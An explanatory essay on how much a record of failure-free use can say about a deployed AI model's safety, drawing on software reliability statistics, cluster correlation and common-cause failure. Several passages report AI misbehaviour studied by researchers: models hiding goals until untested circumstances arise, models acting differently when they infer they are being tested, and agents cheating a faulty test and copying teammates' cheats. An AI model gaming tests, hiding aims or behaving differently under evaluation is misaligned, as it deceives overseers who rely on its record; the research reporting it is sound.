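# What counts as independent operating exposure for a deployed AI model

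## How a record of safe operation becomes a safety claim

Operating exposure is the amount of real use in which a system could have failed, counted in a stated unit such as hours of flight, demands on a reactor's shutdown system, or conversations with a chatbot. Engineers have long treated it as evidence of safety. If a system has run for years without a disaster, the chance of one tomorrow is presumably small, and statistics offers several ways to estimate it. Most of these methods come from medicine and from the assessment of software in aircraft and nuclear plants. The specialists who worked on them found that a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than people tend to expect.

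Reviewers of AI models have begun to use the same kind of evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident had the model not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. In its summary, METR did not quantify how much those weeks raised its confidence.

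### From zero failures to a number

Let the failure rate p be the probability of a severe failure in one unit of exposure. A severe failure is whatever harmful event the safety claim is about, and the assessor has to define it before counting starts. Suppose p is the same for every unit and the units are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the probability of failure in another. Then one unit passes without failure with probability 1 − p, and n units in a row pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

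If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have given the observed run less than a 5% chance. The boundary is the value for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which states that after n independent units without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a bound of about 4.6/n.

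In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule of three. Some surgeons were then reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated 300 times without cutting a bile duct can rule out, at 95% confidence, a risk above 1 in 100, but not a risk of 1 in 200.

The rule can also be used to calculate how much exposure a claim requires. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) states that an assessor needs 3 × 10ˣ failure-free units to claim a failure probability below 10⁻ˣ with 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10ˣ to claim it with 99% confidence.

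| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free exposure for 95% | Failure-free exposure for 99% | Where such a target occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands | a reactor's primary protection system |
| below 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands | strictest level of the standard IEC 61508 for functions that act on demand |
| below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 460 million hours | strictest level of IEC 61508 for functions that run continuously |
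| below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | catastrophic failure conditions in civil airliners |
| below 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 trillion hours | 4.6 trillion hours | a safety-critical processor for urban trains |

IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Ladkin notes that its numerical targets apply to whole safety functions, including hardware, and that it sets none for software alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) collected the airliner and train targets in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* as examples of what industry was asking for. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years.

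The target of 10⁻³ comes from a real case described in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997). A utility company offered its regulator a statistical test of the software meant to shut down a nuclear reactor. The company's simulator could produce realistic emergencies, and the parties agreed to test 5,000 of them with no failures allowed. (The exact number for 99% confidence is 4,603.) The target could be so modest because the plant had other lines of defense, including a simple backup system with no software.

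Littlewood and Wright then warned against reading too much into a pass. Being 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is somewhere between 0.001 and 1, and the test doesn't show where. So an assessor cannot calculate the chance of a safe year by treating the probability as 0.001. They also considered what should happen after a system fails the test and engineers fix the fault. Restarting the same test from zero is not strict enough, because a system that keeps retaking it will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate. They calculated that a failure on the 1,000th demand should raise the requirement to 5,635 further demands without a failure, about a thousand more than in the original test.

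### The limits found in 1993

Running a few thousand simulated emergencies is practical, but the lower rows of the table require more exposure than is practical to obtain. Two 1993 papers made this point in different ways.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, covers flight-control software and similar systems. It uses a requirement typical of the field, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With one system on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years. The wait falls in proportion to the number of copies tested, to 11,415 years with 100 copies and 114 years with 10,000. Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that a tester could rarely afford more than ten.

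Butler and Finelli considered the obvious ways around the problem. Fixing bugs improves a program, but each remaining bug is rarer than the last. For one experimental program, they projected that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before it met the target, and that the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faster testing works for some systems. A program that needs a tenth of a second per input and receives one input a month in service could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. Flight-control software gains nothing from faster testing because it already handles ten or more inputs every second in service.

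The remaining option was redundancy, but the argument for it assumed that failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, a voting mechanism takes the majority answer, and each version fails once in a million runs. At one run per second, independent failures would give the whole system a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour, and observation cannot easily establish the true value. If each version failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, independence would imply a joint failure rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The true rate might be a thousand times higher, and a hundred years of testing would still most likely show no joint failures. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, they found so many more joint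 failures than independence predicts that they could reject the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Littlewood and Strigini asked a more direct question: after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, what is the chance that it will run for a further time t? They answered as Bayesians, who start from a prior (a probability distribution that expresses what an observer believes beforehand) and update it on the evidence. For an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate, and so spreads belief evenly over all possible rates, the answer is

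t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of running for another t hours without a failure is one half. An observer who has seen a thousand hours without a failure should therefore expect even odds of another thousand, and would need to see a billion such hours to expect even odds of another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves called the even spread of belief rather unrealistic. Statisticians have several standard ways of expressing ignorance, and these give different answers when there have been no failures. One common alternative would put the chance of a second clean period at about 71% instead of 50%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats this disagreement as a reason to state real prior knowledge openly, and adds that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. None of this closes a gap of several orders of magnitude,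 and 71% is still far from the near-certainty that a safety case needs.

Real prior knowledge does help, but Littlewood and Strigini showed how much of it the observer needs. They considered a system that had run for 1,000 hours of testing without failure and was required to have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. They asked what an observer would have to believe before the test in order to accept the system after it. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave the system a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and in another, 49.9%. The observer's final confidence therefore came almost entirely from prior belief rather than from the test.

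### Later restatements

The argument still holds up, though some of its details have changed. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish about software. They explained that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. If they were writing the paper again, they said, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can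 be in the claim and its underlying assumptions.

The problem arose again with self-driving cars. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues accepted that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles and asked how much knowledge from before the test could help. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence consistent with the limited prior beliefs an assessor can justify. Their follow-up, *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020), concluded that the method makes some claims feasible but that other targets will stay too high to verify in practice.

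The exchange closest to the case of AI models took place on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, and Chambers (2025) quotes it at length in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. It began with a calculation by the research organization RAND that 100 cars driving day and night would need about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles required for a certain safety claim. Derek Jones, a software engineer, asked why anyone would stop at 100 cars, since a fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, not whether a fleet already on the road had turned out to be safe. Aviation authorities can see in retrospect that most large airliners had low accident rates, but at certification they need to know whether a particular new type will be one of the exceptions.

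Large fleets gather evidence quickly, and Jones was right that the 400-year figure depends on an arbitrary fleet size. But evidence from mass use arrives after the decision it would have helped most, and early users carry the risk while it accumulates.

### Ten billion conversations

A deployed AI model is like Jones's fleet, but to a greater degree. The model is a large set of numerical weights produced by training, which the provider loads onto many machines at once. Each running instance is a copy with the same weights. A version is the model as released, and it lasts until the weights, instructions or safeguards change. Providers release new versions often, sometimes within months. Together, the copies can handle more conversations in a day than a test laboratory could stage in years. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, which divides the waiting time by the number of copies, 10 million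 copies would complete the million-year test in about six weeks.

Tests before release cover far fewer outputs than deployment does. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) drew 9,000 outputs from each model it examined. If a model produced no harmful output in a test of that size, the rule of three would bound its failure rate at 1 in 3,000. Over 10 billion conversations, that rate would still allow more than 3 million failures, so a developer has reason to cite the deployment record instead.

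Suppose a model has held 10 billion conversations in a year and nobody has recorded a severe failure. These figures are invented. The rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound on the severe failure rate of 3/10¹⁰ per conversation, or about one in 3.3 billion.

The bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ can't be compared directly with the airliner failure target of 10⁻⁹, because the units and the volume of use differ. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting that target over 30 years. A model exactly at its bound would be expected to fail severely three times in the next year if use stayed at 10 billion conversations. That is the worst case the record leaves open at 95% confidence, and the true number may be far lower. The Bayesian formula gives an even chance that another 10 billion conversations will pass without a severe failure.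 If use tripled to 30 billion, the chance of a year without one would fall to one in four. So for someone who knows nothing else about the model, 10 billion conversations without a severe failure do not make a second such year likely. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as tests, safeguards or an understanding of how the model works.

The bound also covers severe failures as a class and does not show that any particular kind of failure is absent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a developer could watch real use for an arbitrarily long time and still not see every way a system can fail.

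And all of this takes the bound at face value. It holds only under the following assumptions:

- **Each conversation is a separate chance to fail.** The calculation counts 10 billion independent trials with one constant failure rate. Conversations that repeat the same request, or that belong to the same user's project, may carry much less information than their number suggests.
- **Copies do not fail together.** All of them run the same weights, so a single fault or a single outside event could affect every copy at once. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A year in which the triggering event never occurred would look perfectly clean.
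- **Past use resembles the use that the claim is about.** Ladkin insists that the two distributions of inputs be identical. If nearly all the conversations concerned recipes and homework, they may reveal little about the few in which one mistake could cause irreversible harm.
- **Someone would have noticed a severe failure.** The count in the formula is of failures that happened, while the record contains only those that a person or a monitoring system detected and wrote down.
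- **The system stayed the same.** Chambers takes the hard line that every change to a line of code, or to a parameter in a neural network, invalidates a claim based on safe operating hours. Even on a more lenient view, a record that spans several versions is not straightforwardly a record of the current one.
- **The assessor is certain of everything above.** The formula 3/n has no term for doubt about its own assumptions. An assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the conversations were not independent cannot claim 95% confidence in the bound on the strength of the count alone.

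## Choosing what to count and allowing for related queries

The bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ treats each of the 10 billion conversations as one independent chance to fail. Whatever is counted as one chance to fail is the unit of exposure, and the right unit depends on the safety claim. The same year of use might contain 50 billion queries, tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a few hundred million users, and one trained model, and an assessor could count any of these instead.

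### Units and the claims they support

| Unit | Claim it can support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Token | how often a fault appears per amount of text | each token depends on the ones before it |
| Query | the chance that one response does severe harm | later queries depend on earlier ones |
| Conversation | the chance that an exchange started afresh ends in severe failure | lengths vary, and memory can link conversations |
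| Agent task or hour | the chance that delegated work causes severe harm | tasks may share files, tools and records |
| User | the chance that a person comes to severe harm over some period | some people use the model far more than others |
| Version | the chance that a release of this kind has a severe fault | there are few releases, and each builds on the last |
| Training run | the chance that a training method produces a dangerous model | there are usually only a handful |

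(An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.)

Counting in smaller units gives a smaller bound but no more information. If each of 10¹⁰ conversations contains five queries, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/(5 × 10¹⁰), or 6 × 10⁻¹¹, per query. Each conversation has five chances to fail, so its bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same as if conversations had been counted directly. The per-query bound is misleading only when someone quotes it without its unit or compares it with a target for whole conversations.

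Published rates also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both figures describe the same use of the same product but differ by a factor of seven.

The failures and the exposure also have to be in the same unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the published documentation for Anthropic's model Claude 2. Testers tried 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each (1,640 in all), and found a problem with four of the prompts. The documentation does not give the number of bad responses, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble but not the share of responses that are bad, which is closer to what users experience.

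The choice of unit matters most for traits fixed in training. Suppose the claim is that a company's training method does not produce models with hidden goals, meaning aims that a model conceals and pursues when it gets the chance. The 10 billion conversations all come from one trained model, so the sample size for this claim is one. Setting n = 1 in the formula from the previous section gives 1 − p = 0.05, or p = 0.95. Even if the assessor somehow knew that this model had no hidden goals, the method could still produce hidden goals in up to 95% of training runs. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 separately trained models, all free of hidden goals.

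The conversations are evidence about whether this particular model has a hidden goal, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the goal would show itself. Let q be the chance that a model with such a goal would reveal it in any one conversation. A clean record of n conversations multiplies the odds that the goal exists by (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were one in 100 million, 10 billion conversations would multiply the odds by about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the assessor could disregard the possibility. If the goal affects behavior only in circumstances that have not yet arisen, q is zero and the record leaves the odds unchanged. Kaur describes a related limit for tests. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, all the results reflect that single choice, and more tests cannot reveal more about the model than the choice does.

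### The case for counting queries

For a claim about one model's failure rate, queries to that model can be independent even though the same weights answer all of them.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain why for conventional programs. If a program's output depends only on its current input, its failures are systematic, since an input that causes a failure once will cause it every time. But if the inputs are drawn independently at random from a fixed distribution, the successes and failures behave like tosses of a biased coin, which statisticians call a Bernoulli process. The failure rate p is the total probability of all the inputs on which the program fails.

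The argument extends to language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Let f(x) be the chance that the model fails severely on query x, and D(x) the probability that a user sends that query. The overall failure rate is

p = Σ D(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible queries. If each query is a fresh draw from D and the model uses fresh random numbers each time, then every query fails with probability p, whatever happened on the others. Drawing repeatedly from one urn, and replacing the ball each time, does not make the draws dependent. It is the reason they are informative about that urn. So with fixed weights and a stable, independent stream of queries, 10 billion queries really are 10 billion independent pieces of evidence about p. They are evidence about this model under this distribution, and nothing else.

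Ladkin and Littlewood are strict about when an assessor may use this reasoning. They require the assessor to establish three conditions:

1. The software's operation is a Bernoulli process or, for continuous operation, a Poisson process, which is the equivalent in continuous time.
2. Failure detection is perfect, with no missed failures and no false alarms.
3. The history of operation, together with what is known about the intended future use, rigorously meets the requirements for drawing conclusions from such a process. These include the identical distribution of past and future inputs already mentioned.

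They illustrate the first condition with a client who wants to run critical software on an existing operating system. The client has detailed logs covering about 10⁸ hours without a relevant failure. The intended use falls under the second-strictest level of IEC 61508, for which 46 million failure-free hours would give 99% confidence. On a simple count, the client has more than twice the evidence needed.

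Ladkin and Littlewood reject the count because an operating system carries its internal state from one hour to the next. The only plausible independent unit is a whole run, from starting the machine to shutting it down, and one input is everything that arrives during that run, including its order and timing. If a typical run lasted 1,000 hours, the client would have 100,000 units instead of 100 million. Hardly any of those long inputs would have occurred twice, so it is hard to see how the client could show that future use will follow the same distribution.

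Even a restart may not separate one run from the next. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux operating system leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts so that it can use the leftover contents to generate random numbers. Someone reportedly cleared that memory to tidy up, and the random-number generator stopped working properly. Because some memory contents survive from the previous run, the standard mathematics does not strictly apply.

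A program with memory can still provide independent trials if it resets reliably. A reactor's protection system, for example, may collect sensor readings over a short period, act on them, and return to its initial state. Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of readings between two resets as one input, and each cycle as one trial. A conversation with a chatbot has the same structure if the model retains nothing from earlier conversations. The conversation is therefore a better default unit than the query, because queries within a conversation depend on one another and separate conversations need not.

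### How real use breaks the assumption

Real traffic departs from independent draws in several ways, most plainly through repetition. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that one prompt template appeared in as many as 81,196 of its conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a filter that removed frequently repeated queries from a larger release of WildChat, cutting 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge spikes in WildChat traffic to automated use, with many prompts built on identical templates for tasks such as translation. A free service probably attracts more of this traffic than a paid one, so the proportions may not carry over to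 paid services. A template with new text in it is not quite the same query, but 81,196 uses of one template are still not 81,196 independent draws.

Business software creates a similar pattern, because requests from one application usually begin with the same instructions. *DualMap* (2026), a paper on serving models efficiently, found that in a workload of agents and tools, 76% of requests had prompts in which at least half of the text matched the beginning of an earlier prompt. One badly worded instruction can therefore reach thousands of requests, although shared text does not prove that they fail together.

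Agents can also influence one another directly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The weights never changed, so tests of isolated agents would have missed most of this cheating.

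Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied it. Much of the dependence also disappeared when a new agent took over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figure was 39%. For agents that share a workspace, then, the team or project is a safer unit to count than the task.

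Memory links conversations that would otherwise be separate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another, because some dangers are visible only across several conversations that each look harmless alone. In OpenAI's tests, the notes made responses safer. But a conversation that begins with notes from an earlier one no longer starts from a fixed state. For harms that build up across conversations, the natural unit to count is the user over a period of time.

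Conversation length also matters. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violated its safeguards. The failure probability therefore varies from one query to the next, and a record made up mostly of short exchanges provides little evidence about long ones.

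Finally, some users are looking for failures. According to Kaur, someone who tries a hundred ways of extracting dangerous instructions, adjusting each attempt in light of the last, has run only one trial. An independent repetition would have to start from the beginning, with another person or at least no shared information. But counting such a search as one ordinary conversation may greatly understate the evidence it provides. Kaur considers a search that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it finds nothing, it provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure from a fixed test in which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often.

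### Correcting for clusters

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for related observations. Suppose the n conversations fall into clusters of m, such as 25 uses of the same template. Each conversation scores 1 if it fails severely and 0 if it doesn't. Every score has mean p and variance v = p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between any two scores in the same cluster, so their covariance is rv, and assume different clusters are independent.

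The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r]

For independent conversations it would be mv. The factor by which clustering increases the variance is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the actual number of conversations by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would carry as much information:

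effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. When r is 0, the count stays the same, and when r is 1, every conversation in a cluster has the same outcome, so the cluster counts once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related adjustment for grouped test questions and describes it as a sliding scale between these two cases.

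In the running example, suppose that m = 25 and r = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, so the 10 billion conversations count as about 770 million independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3.9 × 10⁻⁹, or about one severe failure in 256 million conversations. A model with that failure rate would on average fail severely 39 times in the next 10 billion conversations, compared with three times at the original bound.

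For rare failures, r is very nearly the chance that a second conversation in a cluster fails, given that the first one did. With r = 0.5, when one conversation fails, on average 12 of the other 24 in its cluster also fail, making 13 failures in total. The 39 failures therefore amount to about three batches of 13. A clean record limits the number of such batches.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only a first approximation, because the design effect describes variance, not the probability of seeing no failures. A more exact method assumes that each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). With the same m and r, the resulting beta-binomial model gives a bound of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, roughly half the simpler figure. The bound is lower because some affected clusters in this model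 contain only one or two failures, so the same number of failures would be spread over more clusters and be harder to miss. The simpler figure is the cautious one, since for rare failures in clusters of equal size, no pattern with a correlation of r or less can make the bound higher than 3 divided by the effective sample size.

When cluster sizes differ, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests using the average size as a reasonable approximation. This works poorly if a few clusters are enormous. If 50 of 100 conversations use one template and the other 50 are unrelated, the average cluster contains about two conversations. But repeating the derivation with unequal sizes shows that m should be the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen conversation belongs to, which here is 25.5. This second average is the appropriate one for traffic that includes a template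 with 81,196 uses.

### Choosing r when nothing has failed

The value of 0.5 for r was an assumption, and r cannot be estimated from this record. An estimate of r compares how much outcomes vary between clusters with how much they vary overall. In a record without failures, every score is zero, so nothing varies and the estimate is zero divided by zero. The record would look the same whether failures affected single conversations at random or always affected a whole cluster at once. Kaur therefore asks evaluators to report either an estimate of r or an upper limit on it.

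An assessor can look for guidance in outcomes common enough to measure. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and repeated each judgment ten times. On the benchmark's balanced set of questions, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repetition would hardly have helped, because the effective size of a single cluster approaches 1/r as m grows, and 1/r is only two when r is 0.5.

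Other tasks give different values. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people in their answers, reports a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. For agents, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran 108 professional tasks five times each. Depending on the model, between 54% and 82% of the tasks received the same grade (pass, partial or fail) in all five runs. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the task, but it can still change from one run to the next.

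Studies that repeat harmful prompts come closer to testing for severe failure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, with different random settings. A judging model labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts received the same label all 20 times. Unstable prompts, meaning those where fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, were concentrated where the rules are unclear. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

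Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, also found that failures were "highly concentrated". When four models answered each prompt three times, the average failure rate was 14.4%, yet 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures, compared with about 63% if every response had failed independently at the average rate. Some of the excess arises because one model failed much more often than the others. The test also removed most of the deliberate randomness from the responses, which makes repeated answers more alike than they would be in many products.

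The concentration is only partial. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater took up to 100 samples per prompt, and for every model, fewer prompts were still free of failures at the end than after three samples. Broadwater treated the responses as independent and acknowledged that any correlation between them would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Larsen's stable prompts might also fail with more sampling, since 20 refusals in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% on that prompt.

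Repeating a prompt is therefore a good way to test whether the model handles that prompt reliably, but it reveals little about other prompts. If severe failures follow the same pattern, a million clean uses of one template are very weak evidence about a slightly different request that nobody has made yet. It is uncertain whether they do, because the failures in these studies were frequent enough to count in small samples, and several of the models were much weaker than current ones. The correlation for a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations could be higher or lower.

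An assessor who cannot justify a value for r can set it to 1, which counts each cluster once. The table shows results for several values of r, with the 10 billion conversations grouped first in clusters of 25 and then in clusters of 10,000.

| r | Effective sample size, clusters of 25 | Upper bound | Effective sample size, clusters of 10,000 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
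| 0.01 | 8.1 billion | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 2.9 billion | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 10 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 770 million | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 400 million | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

With clusters of 25, raising r from 0.5 to its most pessimistic value less than doubles the bound. Cluster size matters far more. An assessor could group the same conversations by template, by user or by the application that sent them. A million applications with 10,000 conversations each would produce the right-hand columns, where a correlation of only 0.01 weakens the original bound by a factor of 100.

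## Comparing copies of one model with separate aircraft and reactors

The correlations in the previous section came from conversations that resemble one another. Copies of a model can also fail together when their conversations have nothing in common, because they share weights, instructions and supporting services, and because the same events affect all of them at once. Airliners of one type also have a great deal in common, so the difference between their operating records and those of model copies is in how independent they are, not in whether they are independent.

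### Random failure and design failure

A random failure comes from wear, damage or manufacturing variation in one machine. A turbine blade may crack early in one engine and late in another, and neither crack affects the other engine. A design failure comes from a mistake in the plans, so every machine built from them contains it. Software doesn't wear out, and copying it introduces no manufacturing variation, so nearly all its faults are design faults. The same is true of a model's weights, because although they come from training rather than plans, every copy contains the same flaws.

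A fleet with a design fault need not fail all at once, because something has to trigger the fault. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are an example. The US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft describes the fault (FAA, 2022). The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In unusual situations, such as an approaching stall, these engines made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing compensated with a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. If the sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and if the pilots corrected with the trim switch, it pushed again five seconds after they released it.

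Every MAX had this fault, but it was dangerous only on an aircraft whose sensor also gave a false reading. The trigger on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018 was specific to that aircraft. An earlier repair had left a replacement sensor mis-calibrated, and nobody had noticed.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the aircraft entered passenger service in May 2017 and had its first fatal crash 17 months later, which killed all 189 people on board. A second crash less than five months after that killed 157. The fault had been present on every flight during the 17 months without a fatal crash.

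Those flights were still worth counting because sensors mostly fail separately, so each flight was a fairly independent chance for the shared fault to appear. A larger fleet would have exposed it sooner. If the trigger had been a date or a faulty satellite signal, every aircraft in the air could have encountered it at the same moment, and earlier flights would have given no warning, however many there were.

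The FAA treated the crashes as evidence about the whole type. Nine days after the first, it ordered all crews to use a revised procedure, and three days after the second, it grounded the fleet. Boeing then rewrote the software to compare the aircraft's two sensors and ignore both if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees. The FAA also found a shared fault in the alert meant to warn pilots that the sensors disagreed. The alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

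### The beta factor

Nuclear risk analysts start from machines that are supposed to fail separately and ask how often they won't. A reactor may have two cooling pumps, either of which is enough by itself. Both could still fail together if they contain the same defective part, if one maintenance crew makes the same mistake on each, or if water floods the room. Analysts often model this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that are common-cause:

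β = common-cause failure rate / total failure rate

Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands, so p = 10⁻³. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in a million demands. If β is 0.1, the chance that both fail is

βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 10⁻⁴ + (9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

That is about 100 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the common-cause term. Analysts without data on a particular component often start with a value of about 0.1. The model is crude because it assumes that a common-cause event disables the whole group. More detailed models allow for events that disable only part of it.

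The beta factor, β, puts aircraft and AI models on one scale. For cracked turbine blades, β is close to 0. For copies of a model, it depends on the trigger as well as the weights. If an unusual request from one user triggers a fault, the copies will fail one at a time even though they all share the fault, as the MAX aircraft did. Many copies may fail together if the trigger is a change to their shared instructions or an event in the news. Like the correlation r, β cannot be estimated from a record that contains no failures.

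### A million copies

Suppose a million copies run every day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing severely on any given day. If they fail independently, an average of one fails each day. The chance that none fails on a given day is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, which is about e⁻¹, or 37%. The chance of 1,000 days in a row without a severe failure is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

Suppose instead that the copies fail only together, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure each day. The chance of 1,000 days without a failure is then (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000, or about 0.999. The average wait for a failure is about 2,700 years, but when it comes, all million copies fail at once.

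Both cases average one failure a day in the long run. A clean record of 1,000 days rules out independent failure at this rate with near certainty, but it provides almost no evidence about joint failure. Ruling out joint failure at the same rate with 95% confidence would take 3 million clean days, or about 8,200 years, and running more copies would not shorten that time. In design-effect terms, each day is a single cluster of a million copies with r = 1.

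Real systems presumably fall between these extremes. The table keeps each copy's failure rate at one in a million per day and varies the share of failures that are common-cause.

| β | Separate failures per day, on average | Chance of 1,000 clean days | Average wait for a mass failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | never happens |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | e⁻⁹⁰⁰ | 27,000 years |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 3,000 years |
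| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 2,800 years |
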